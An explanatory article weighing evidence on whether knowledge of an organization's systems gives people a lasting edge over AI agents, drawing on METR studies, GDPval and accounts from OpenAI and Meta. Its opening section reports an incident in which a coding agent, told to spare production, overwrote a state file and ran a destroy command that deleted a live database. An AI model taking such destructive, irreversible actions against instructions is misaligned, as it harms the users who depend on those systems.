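# Is Operational Context a Durable Human Advantage over AI Agents?

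## What is operational context, and when would it be a lasting human advantage?

Operational context is knowledge of a particular organization that a task depends on but its instructions do not state, such as what is currently running, why people built things the way they did, and what will stop working if someone switches off a given server. Employees pick it up over months and years, much of it without trying. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools in a loop to do things like read files, issue commands, and check the results. It starts without this context. People who run computer systems often argue that missing context now limits agents more than missing ability does. If they are right and the gap lasts, people who know an organization from the inside will keep an advantage even over agents that match them in skill.

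### How an agent deleted a production database

In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, lost the database behind its courses while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was changing his infrastructure. He describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) and in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* Grigorev knew Terraform, the tool involved in the accident, well enough to teach it.

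An engineer using Terraform lists in files the servers, databases and networks that should exist, and the program creates, changes or deletes real ones to match. To do this, it needs a record, called the "state", of which real resource corresponds to which entry in the files. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that Terraform keeps the state by default in a file in the folder where the engineer runs the command.

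Grigorev wanted to move a second website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent recommended a separate Terraform setup for it, but he added the site to the setup that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He was on a new laptop when the deployment began. He had assumed that the state file, Terraform's record of what exists, was in shared online storage, but it was still on his old laptop. Without it, Terraform planned to build everything from scratch, about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. He had set the agent to skip requests for permission, and some of the duplicates already existed by the time he stopped it.

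Grigorev told Rootly that, for the cleanup, he instructed the agent to leave production alone, delete only the new resources, and show him the list first. While the agent worked through the duplicates, he fetched the old state file from the old laptop as a zip archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one, so Terraform's record now described the live course platform.

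The agent next proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the Terraform state, arguing that resources created through Terraform are cleaner to remove through Terraform. That seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let the agent run it. At about eleven, the command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. The nightly backups were lost too, because deleting a managed database on AWS also deleted its automatic snapshots. AWS support found a copy that customers cannot see and restored it about 24 hours later, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

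Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was real. That mistake explains the duplicates but not quite the deletion, which happened after the agent had received the complete, correct record. An hour earlier, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates.

So who knew what? The two accounts allow a fairly exact answer.

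| Fact | The agent | Grigorev |
|---|---|---|
| The two sites were safer in separate setups | Recommended it | Heard the advice and declined it |
| The state file was on the old laptop | Could not see it | Had forgotten; worked it out from the oversized plan |
| The old state file had replaced the new one | Made the replacement | Did not notice |
| Deleting the database deletes its snapshots | No warning in either account | Did not know |

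Only the location of the state file comes close to the usual picture, in which the person has information the machine lacks, and the person had forgotten even that.

### Live state, history and infrastructure

The case contains all three parts of operational context. *Live state* is what is running, deployed, broken or in progress now. Here, that included which AWS resources were serving students and which state file was in the folder at eleven o'clock, a fact that had changed within the hour. *Organizational history* is past decisions, failures, promises and exceptions, and the reasons for them. Grigorev had merged two projects to save a few dollars, and had recently changed laptops. *Infrastructure* is what the systems consist of and how their parts depend on each other. The two sites shared a network, development and production shared one state file, and the backups depended on the database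 they were supposed to protect.

A practitioner writing for CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, divides the subject differently, into four bodies of knowledge behind every operational decision: code, the infrastructure as it actually exists, signals from running systems, and what people have learned from past incidents and design choices. The writer argues that each has decent tools of its own, and that the problem is decisions that need all four together. Mohan Krishna Mannava, in INFORMS's *Context is Key* (2026), uses "operational context" more narrowly, only for signals about whether data is reliable enough to act on.

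An agent can hold such facts in its model's weights or in its context window. The weights are the numerical settings that training adjusts, and they carry whatever the model has absorbed from its training text. The context window is all the text the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the output of its commands. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives its size as up to a million tokens, or pieces of words, on the company's current models. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

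The location of Grigorev's state file was in neither the model's weights nor its context window. No public text contained it, so the model could not have learned it in training. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), written from inside Yahoo, makes the general point that more training on public text cannot close a gap in knowledge that is private to one organization. Private facts normally have to enter through the context window, either because somebody types them in or because the agent looks them up. The agent often does this through a connector, which is software that lets it read or act on another system, such as a ticket tracker or a cloud account. According to Anthropic, Claude's connectors give the model the same permissions as the person using it, so it cannot read a file that person cannot read.

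Having a fact within reach is still some way from grasping it. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied how pilots and military commanders make decisions, divided what she called situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together in light of one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. A novice can perceive everything an expert perceives and fail at the second level. (In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is under test or in real use, which is the sense in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and *The Reasoning Trap* (2026).)

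Endsley also listed the errors that occur at each level, and a medical paper, *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, reproduces the list. It fits the February evening well. The failures of perception include unavailable data (the agent did not have the state file), memory loss (Grigorev forgot the file) and failure to monitor (the unpacking of the archive went unchecked). The failures of understanding include using an incorrect mental model, and both Grigorev and the agent acted as though the state file still described the duplicates. Grigorev's projection also failed. He stayed calm when the site went down because he expected to find the two o'clock backup.

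The agent's decisive failure seems to have been one of understanding. It had unpacked the file itself, so a wider search or another connector would not obviously have helped.

### Context, skill and authority

The agent seems to have lacked context rather than competence. It handled Terraform and AWS fluently, and its advice to keep the projects apart was better than the decision Grigorev made. A fair test for missing context is whether supplying the missing fact, and changing nothing else, would change the outcome. The agent was already under instruction to spare production, so if Grigorev had typed that the state file in the folder now described production, the agent would very likely not have proposed `destroy`. An equally skilled person on their first day would have lacked much the same facts. Bakal likewise argues that institutional knowledge separates an engineer with years in the organization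 from a technically skilled newcomer.

Missing context is hard to separate from missing skill in one part of this incident. A careful engineer opens an unfamiliar state file before deleting anything, and knowing when to look is a skill. Grigorev told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would not have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run the command. Some of what went wrong was therefore a failure to check, and a better model might check more often without being told more about DataTalks.Club.

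Authority and access are both different from knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) distinguishes an AI system's access, the channels through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, its authorisations to take specific actions. An agent could know every relevant fact about a company and have no right to decide anything. Grigorev's agent was free to do nearly anything, but its information was incomplete.

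Grigorev says that since the outage he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and that he reads every plan and runs every destructive step himself. These changes didn't teach the agent anything about his systems. He also calls the incident his own fault, which is a claim about accountability. A company may have a person approve an agent's changes because the person knows more, or because somebody has to be accountable. Only the person's greater knowledge would be an advantage in operational context.

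### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak claim is that agents lack operational context today, and practitioners make it with some confidence. The CNCF article, based on a day of discussion with senior engineers in Bengaluru, concludes that the bottleneck is context, not model quality. Bakal says nearly the same of software development in large companies. Mannava makes the claim about data, arguing that people know "revenue" means different things in different systems and that quarter-end figures take time to settle, while agents need someone to spell this out.

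Most of this evidence is testimony, and some of it comes from people with a remedy to recommend. Mannava relies on surveys, several of them by software vendors. Bakal has data from Yahoo, where 67 engineers answered a survey about a library of 87 packages of internal knowledge written for agents, and reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. That is decent evidence that supplying context helps, but it does not show whether a better model without the library would have helped more, so it cannot establish whether context or the model is the bottleneck.

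The strong claim is that agents will still lack operational context when they match people in skill. This does not follow from the weak claim, and the strongest advocates of the weak claim do not seem to believe the strong one. They treat the gap as an engineering problem. Bakal wants companies to write their knowledge down in units that agents can act on. The CNCF author wants a continuously updated graph connecting code, infrastructure, signals and past incidents, and expects agents to become more autonomous as the context improves. Mannava recommends a shared layer of business definitions.

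A defender of the strong claim has to name some part of operational context that such engineering will not provide. Three serious candidates are tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words or cannot; dispersed knowledge, which is spread across many people, none of whom has all of it; and whatever an agent could acquire only through continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. The defender also has to compare agents with actual people, whose knowledge is patchy. For example, Grigorev was the only person running his system, but he was wrong about where its state file was and what would happen to its backups.

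This reference's own example, with invented numbers, helps show what the strong claim requires. Let *r* be the share of the relevant context that the organization has recorded anywhere, *a* the share of those records that the agent is allowed to access, and *u* the share of what it accesses that it uses correctly. The agent then has *r* × *a* × *u* of the context. With values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, that is about 34%. If an experienced employee has 50%, the employee is well ahead and the weak claim is true.

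If the company then connects the agent to more of its systems, so that *a* rises to 0.95, the agent holds 0.53 and passes the employee, even though the model has not improved and nobody has written down anything new. The agent draws level when *a* is about 0.89. An advantage that depends on the agent's limited access can therefore disappear when the company changes its access policy. An advantage that depends on *r* is more durable. Even with perfect access and perfect use, the agent can hold at most 0.7, so an employee who held 0.75, much of it never recorded, would stay ahead on these terms however good the model became.

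The product omits some factors that favor the agent and others that favor the employee. Agents can ask people questions, observe systems directly and infer what nobody recorded, so *r* is not a strict ceiling. The shares are also not independent. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the context window fills, so giving an agent access to more records may lower the share that it uses well. If *u* fell from 0.8 to 0.7 as *a* rose to 0.95, the agent would hold 0.47, still less than the employee. Wider access also brings in outdated instructions, which the CNCF article considers arguably worse than none because they can lead to confident but wrong action.

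A share also gives every fact equal weight, but in operations some facts matter more than others. Grigorev's agent may have had most of the relevant information about his systems when it ran the last command, but it failed to use the fact that the state file now described production.

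## How much does knowing the system already help?

The shares in that example were invented. Researchers have studied the question less directly, by timing people who know a system against people who don't, and by giving the same model more or less information about a task. Most of this work comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Ideally, a study would compare high-context workers, who already know the system they work on, with low-context workers, who are equally skilled but don't know it. The main difficulty is finding workers who are equally skilled.

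### Outside contractors on METR's own code

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses "context" to mean much the same as operational context. For instance, someone who maintains a software package may guess a bug's cause from earlier bugs, find the faulty code quickly, and know whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix.

To measure how much knowing the system helps, the researchers took five recent issues (bug reports or requests for changes) that METR's staff needed to resolve in one of its internal code repositories. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, which made six tasks. The researchers recorded how long the repository's maintainers (the people who look after the code) spent on each task. They also gave issues to outside contractors, who were professionals in software, machine learning or security with about five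 years of relevant experience on average. Maintainers then graded the results as they would a colleague's work, from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (ready to use as it is).

Kwa and colleagues report contractor times for four of the six tasks:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plot that fails to save | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
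| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of the double issue (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

This is the source of the finding that outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long. The low end comes from a job the contractor did not really finish. Its grade of 0.25 means the maintainers wanted changes before accepting it, and making those changes would have raised the ratio.

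The ratios vary more than threefold, but the extra time ranges only from 64 to 93 minutes. Contractors seem to need a roughly fixed amount of extra time to read the code, work out how the pieces fit, and find the right file. An extra 80 minutes makes a five-minute job take 17 times as long, but it would add only about a third to the longest of the six tasks, which took a maintainer 235 minutes. No contractor time exists for that task, and longer jobs may well require more context, so four data points are too few to show that the extra time stays fixed.

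A second comparison in the same paper supports this. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, estimates how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors, who had not spent that time, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes. On two tasks estimated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, which was within the estimate. If familiarity with the code saves a mostly fixed amount of time, it helps a great deal with quick fixes but much less with longer projects.

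Other things could also have widened the gap. Some contractors didn't know what DVC was (a tool for tracking versions of data) or needed reminding about bootstrapping, a standard statistical technique. Anyone can look these up, so not knowing them is a gap in skill or general knowledge rather than in knowledge of METR. The issues were also written as notes between colleagues. The whole description of the weighting task was "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." A company hiring an outsider would probably write more than that. The contractors may also have spent some of their time on the mechanics of being tested. METR's researchers watched 50 recordings of contractors on other tasks and found that, on jobs of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

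The sample is also unrepresentative. The maintainers knew this code unusually well, and the repository was small enough for a few people to understand. Four timed tasks from one organization are weak evidence of how much knowing the system would help at a bank or a hospital.

The researchers also ran three models from 2024 on the issues: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Their success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and much lower than the maintainers' times would predict. None of about 30 attempts to write comments in ten files succeeded. But the models failed differently from the contractors. They consistently knew the tools and techniques, but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. This is better evidence for missing context than the contractors' times are, although the models are now about two years old.

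METR's main benchmark tasks are designed to need little context. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* objects that most software development is high-context, so forecasts of when AI will automate programming jobs should compare agents with people who know the code. That seems right for predicting when agents could replace employees, but a manager choosing between an agent and a new contractor would want a comparison with people new to the code. Kwa and colleagues themselves conclude that their time horizons, the lengths of task that agents can complete, probably correspond better to the work of people with little context.

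### The 2025 trial of experienced developers

METR's next study tested AI tools with developers who already knew their projects well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years and had contributed about 1,500 changes each. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real issues, mostly of two hours or less, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

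The work took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial measured how much the AI tools of early 2025 helped 16 developers who knew their systems very well, and the tools slowed them down. It did not measure how much context is worth, because it had no comparison group of developers who lacked it.

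Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's low reliability, and what they call implicit repository context, undocumented knowledge of the codebase that the developers had and the AI lacked.

The evidence for implicit repository context comes mostly from developers' comments. One compared the AI to a new contributor. Another said that the developers know what data the code will have to handle, including an odd backwards-compatibility case that makes one particular line necessary, and that this is very hard to convey to the model. That is a good example of organizational history, but its effect isn't quantified. The researchers also note that they often asked developers pointed questions to explore their own early hypotheses, which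 may have biased the answers.

Before random assignment, developers rated their experience with each task from 1 to 5, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they rated highly. But the top rating was "I am an expert at this type of task", which describes skill at least as much as knowledge of one codebase. METR collected ratings for only the second half of the tasks. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about subgroups, and they call their whole analysis of causes speculative.

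Cursor's unreliability could explain much of the slowdown, even if missing context played no part. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed issues reviewing and cleaning up its output. Developers also didn't always have more context than Cursor, which at least once found a helper function for tests that a developer hadn't known was in the codebase.

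### Why METR no longer relies on the slowdown figure

The 19% figure comes from tools that are now well out of date. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the returning developers' time by 18% (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new recruits' time by 4% (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

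METR does not trust these estimates, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

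The missing developers and tasks are probably those that AI helps most, so the true speedup is likely larger than the estimates. METR now thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

If familiarity with a large, old codebase were the main reason AI failed to help, the new recruits in the follow-up should have gained more, because their projects included smaller and less mature ones. The point estimates suggest they gained less. The intervals overlap too much and the selection problems are too severe for this to refute the familiarity explanation, but the follow-up doesn't support it.

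METR's other estimates of speedup have been larger and just as uncertain. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, which implied that people had worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast with it. The analyst treats those figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The sample was 349 technical workers, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first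 trial had been.

In July, Kwa (2026) used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

Even if the larger estimates are right, they don't show that agents have acquired operational context. The people in these studies mostly worked on systems they knew, and could tell the agent whatever it was missing. If an insider's knowledge and an agent's speed complement each other, we would expect insiders to see a large speedup.

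### What maintainers rejected

Another way to look for missing context is to ask insiders what is wrong with an agent's work. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers from three open-source Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, or proposed changes to the code. Five models wrote them, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, and most had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers did not know which changes AI had written, though they could sometimes have guessed.

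The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points higher on the automated tests than they did with the maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

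The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection from a short list. "Missing context" was not on it, so any division between context and error is a matter of interpretation. A reasonable one looks like this:

| Reason for rejection | What it covers | Missing context or plain error? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The change has bugs or doesn't solve the problem | Mostly error |
| Breaks other code | The change solves the problem but damages something else | Could be either: the agent missed a dependency, but one it could have found in the code |
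| Code quality: style | The code is verbose or clumsy | Error |
| Code quality: standards | The code ignores the project's conventions | Missing context, unless the conventions were there to read |
| Other | The maintainer recorded no specific reason | Unknown |

METR counted style and standards together, and they fall on opposite sides of the line, so its data cannot yield a percentage for context.

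Comparing the five models helps a little, because their results differed on the same issues in the same repositories. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from the most serious kind, failing the automated tests, to code quality alone. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. The later models received no extra information about scikit-learn. Either they had learned more about these well-known public projects in training, or they had become better at inferring a project's conventions from its code. The second possibility would be a rise in *u* from the earlier example, the share of accessible context that an agent uses correctly.

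METR explicitly does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review. They had one attempt each and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise after a reviewer comments. Better prompting, for example with a context file describing the project's conventions, would probably fix many of the problems with quality and standards.

The 68% figure means that maintainers turned down about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, although on average they judged those changes to be 90% of the way to acceptable. METR treats this as noise and subjectivity in the last stretch of a review. If so, when a maintainer rejects an agent's code, part of what the agent lacks is knowledge of that maintainer's taste. A human newcomer would lack that knowledge too, and another maintainer might not share the taste.

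### Shortening the instructions

OpenAI ran the most direct test of what happens when a model has to work out the context for itself. Its benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), is built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and journalists. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished piece of work such as a report or a spreadsheet. Other professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the main results, they rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time.

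Those requests were thorough, and the researchers acknowledge that working out what the task is often takes effort in real jobs. So they wrote shorter versions, on average 42% of the original length. They cut directions to particular data in the reference files, advice on how to approach the problem, and detailed expectations about format. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened tasks, and they report that it struggled to work out the context.

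The design's strength is that only the instructions change, while the model, tasks and reference files stay the same. But the cuts to the instructions removed several different kinds of information. The format a client expects is context. How to approach the problem is closer to professional skill, since a good accountant should not need to be told. The model could still find the data in the files it had, so leaving out the data's location tested its ability to search more than its access to information.

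Patwardhan and colleagues do not describe giving the shortened requests to people, and an experienced professional from another firm might also have done worse with them. The experts who graded the benchmark had judged 89% of the original requests to be about as clear and detailed as instructions in real work, so the short versions may have been vaguer than what most employees receive. But employees manage with vague instructions because they know who is asking and what that person accepted last time. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with colleagues, so the experiment could not show what happens when a model lacks those things.

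### Separating context from skill

Of these experiments, only OpenAI's changes the information while keeping the worker the same, and it tests only one model and a mild kind of context. METR's contractors differed from the maintainers in how well they knew the tools as well as the code. All the developers in the trial knew their projects, and the pull request review didn't compare agents given more context with agents given less. Together, the studies make it likely that knowing a system saves people a lot of time on small jobs, and that models from 2024 and 2025 did worse when they had to work out the context themselves. They don't show how much of either effect is due to context alone.

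For people, a crossover experiment could separate the two. Suppose that Ana maintains repository A, Ben maintains repository B, and each does a task from both. Suppose too that the time a task takes is its difficulty, multiplied by how slow the person generally is, multiplied by a context factor *c* if the person doesn't know the repository. With invented numbers:

| | Task from A | Task from B |
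|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 min | 60 min |
| Ben | 60 min | 40 min |

In this example, knowing the repository makes a person three times as fast. Multiplying the two times on unfamiliar code and dividing by the two times on familiar code gives (60 × 60) / (10 × 40) = 9. Each person's general speed and each task's difficulty appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and leave *c*², which makes the context factor 3. The task from A alone shows a sixfold difference because Ben also takes twice as long at everything. METR's comparison supplies only the column for A, because nobody timed its maintainers on code that the contractors knew.

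The test applied to Grigorev's case was to supply what was missing and change nothing else. This is simpler to do with agents, because a model can attempt the same issue twice without remembering the first attempt. One run would get only the issue, and the other would also get whatever a maintainer would tell a new colleague about it. If both runs failed, the model might lack the skill, or the maintainer might have known something that they did not think to mention.

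## Can agents reach and use what an organization has written down?

Much of what a maintainer would tell a new colleague is already written in a wiki, an old ticket, a chat thread or the code. An agent that could find the right passage and use it well would not need to ask the maintainer. How often an agent can do this depends on the earlier example's *a*, the share of records it can access, and *u*, the share of those it uses correctly. OpenAI and Meta have published accounts of their attempts to raise both, and researchers have begun to test how much written context helps.

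### Following one question

Suppose a marketing manager asks her company's agent how many enterprise customers renewed last quarter, and the answer is 96 under the finance department's current definitions.

The agent first needs permission to read the records. Anthropic's connectors, for example, give it the manager's permissions, so if she can open only European accounts, the agent counts only the 31 renewals in those accounts. The database may return fewer rows without indicating that any are missing.

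The agent also has to find out what "enterprise" means at this company. Company search usually combines keyword matching with a search by meaning, for which software converts each passage in advance into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the software fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and puts them in the model's context window. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It is good at finding text on the right subject, but a close match can be years out of date. Here the closest match is a wiki page that defines an enterprise customer as one paying over $50,000 a year. By that definition 140 enterprise customers renewed, but the company raised the threshold to $100,000 in the spring.

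Current records can also conflict. Finance counts renewed contracts whose previous term ended during the quarter. Sales gets 110 because it counts renewals signed during the quarter, including early renewals of contracts with months left to run. Both counts are reasonable, and which one the manager needs depends on what she wants the number for. A colleague would either know her purpose or ask.

Finally, the agent writes a database query. If some customers hold two contracts and the query counts contracts, it returns 118.

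| Step | What goes wrong | Answer | What the agent lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | It sees only European accounts | 31 | Access |
| Search | It uses the old threshold | 140 | Knowledge that the page is out of date |
| Choice between records | It uses the sales definition | 110 | Knowledge of what the manager needs |
| Query | It counts contracts instead of customers | 118 | Skill |

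None of these numbers looks absurd, so the manager may not notice the mistake. A better model would probably get the query right, and it might also check the page's date and ask which definition she meant. It still could not count accounts it has no permission to see, and could at most tell her that some are missing.

### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI built an agent for this kind of question. The company's own account, *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026), reports that OpenAI's data platform has more than 3,500 internal users and holds over 600 petabytes of data in 70,000 datasets. One employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differed, since some included logged-out users and others didn't. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, which draws on an interview with Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data platform engineering, puts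 the number of tables at 90,000.

The agent ran on GPT-5.2 when Xu and colleagues described it. It gets its context from several places:

- the names of columns, and the queries that people have run before, which show which tables they usually combine;
- descriptions of tables by staff who know them well, including known pitfalls;
- the code that produces each table, which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads to work out what the table really contains;
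- Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages, which hold internal codenames, past incidents and the official definitions of important metrics;
- corrections saved from earlier conversations, a form of memory across sessions;
- live queries to the data warehouse, for when the stored information is missing or stale.

Xu and colleagues emphasize the code that produces a table. Column names show the table's shape, but the code determines what the table leaves out and how often it updates. Reading the code also helps when documentation is out of date. A wiki page about a table can be wrong for years without anybody noticing, but the code is correct by definition, provided the agent reads the current version.

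The agent can also recover some organizational history. When an employee asked why connector use had dipped in December, it answered that a logging fault since 13 November had caused an undercount, which an analyst hired in January would not have known.

People who know the company still supply a good deal of the context that OpenAI's agent uses. Experts write the table descriptions, and employees correct the agent when it makes mistakes. In one case, it couldn't pick out the data from a particular experiment because it had to match an exact string defined elsewhere. A saved memory solved the problem. Staff also write the correct queries for a set of test questions, so that OpenAI can check whether the agent is getting worse. But a person only has to supply each fact once for the agent to use it for everyone.

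OpenAI deliberately kept the permission limit, so the agent can query only the tables that the person asking may query. When it lacks access, it says so or uses other data that the person is allowed to see. Using other data is sensible, but the agent may then answer a slightly different question. To guard against this, it lists its assumptions and links to the underlying results, which helps a reader who knows what to look for.

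Xu and colleagues don't publish an accuracy rate, so the main outside sign of the agent's quality is that employees use it. VentureBeat's headline, *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, may overstate that use. It appears to rest on Tang's remark that over 4,000 employees use the data tools her team provides, and the agent is only one of those tools. But she also says that almost every team in the company uses the agent.

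### Writing things down for agents

A company can put knowledge where the agent already works instead of building better search over scattered records. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Over five months, Codex wrote about a million lines, and three engineers, later seven, steered it through roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, though this and the other figures are again the builder's own.

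The team began with one large AGENTS.md, the usual name for a context file. It failed because it crowded out the task, its rules went stale, and nobody could easily check which rules still held. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for design documents, plans and decision logs in the same repository. Automated checks test whether the documents are up to date and properly linked, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

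Lopopolo's reason for moving everything into the repository is that an agent can't use anything it can't reach while it runs. If a team settles a design question on Slack, the agent has no more information about it than an engineer who joins three months later. The team therefore had to keep writing such decisions down.

This is close to the best case for *r*, the share of relevant context that an organization has recorded. The repository was empty in August 2025, so there were no forgotten decisions that predated the agents, and a handful of engineers could agree to record everything from then on. A bank with 30 years of software can't start that way. Lopopolo warns against assuming the results will generalize without a similar investment.

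Meta (2026) worked on a harder case, an existing data pipeline that spans four repositories, three languages and more than 4,100 files. It had found that agents were slow and unreliable on this pipeline. For example, they did not know that dozens of values marked "deprecated" must stay in the code because older data becomes unreadable without them. An engineer new to the team who did not know this could easily delete one too.

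Meta ran more than 50 specialized agent tasks over the code. Some agents read every file and answered five questions about each module, including what usually breaks and what knowledge was buried in code comments. Others wrote up the answers, criticized the drafts and corrected them. The agents produced 59 context files of 25 to 35 lines each, which record more than 50 patterns that are not obvious from the code. In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with these files made about 40% fewer tool calls. Meta also says that guidance on complex work now takes about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and consultation with engineers.

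Meta says that this knowledge previously "lived only in engineers' heads" and that nobody had written it down, which can't be quite right, since the agents found it by reading code and comments. More likely, nobody had written it down in a form that a newcomer would find. This matters for the durability of the human advantage because some knowledge that looks unwritten leaves enough traces for an agent to reconstruct it. The agents could not have found knowledge that left no trace in the files, and Meta does not estimate how much of it there is.

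The measurements are also limited. Six tasks is a very small sample, and fewer tool calls make the work cheaper but not necessarily more correct. Other AI agents assigned the files' quality scores, which rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5.

### Do context files help?

The controlled experiments are less encouraging than the builders' accounts. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 less familiar ones, whose developers had written context files. Each agent tried every task without a context file and with one that a model had written. It also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' files.

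Compared with having no context file, files written by models lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the well-known projects and by 2% on the others, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files (p = 0.038). The models' files also raised costs by 20% or more. Meta and Bakal both cite this research as evidence that context files reduce success, but the revised paper doesn't support that claim.

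The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not. Most files also contained an overview of the repository, but this did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner, apparently because they could find it without an overview.

Meta objects that models already know projects like Django from training, so a context file about them is redundant. This is a fair objection for the 300 well-known tasks, but the results on the 12 obscure projects were similar. A stronger objection is that even an obscure open-source repository usually holds most of what a contributor needs, so an agent without the context file can still read what the file summarized. An agent can't find a company's private rule this way if the rule never appears in the code, and this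 experiment included few such rules, if any.

In July 2026, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* reported a smaller test with newer models. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs with no context, 56% with the full file and 56% with a set of wiki pages to consult when needed. For Codex, the figures were 59%, 57% and 53%. Khatri examined the near misses and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than information. One agent, for example, built an entire code optimization that was correct in outline but contained a bug. However, with only 17 tasks, the study had a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point effect, so it can rule out only a very large benefit.

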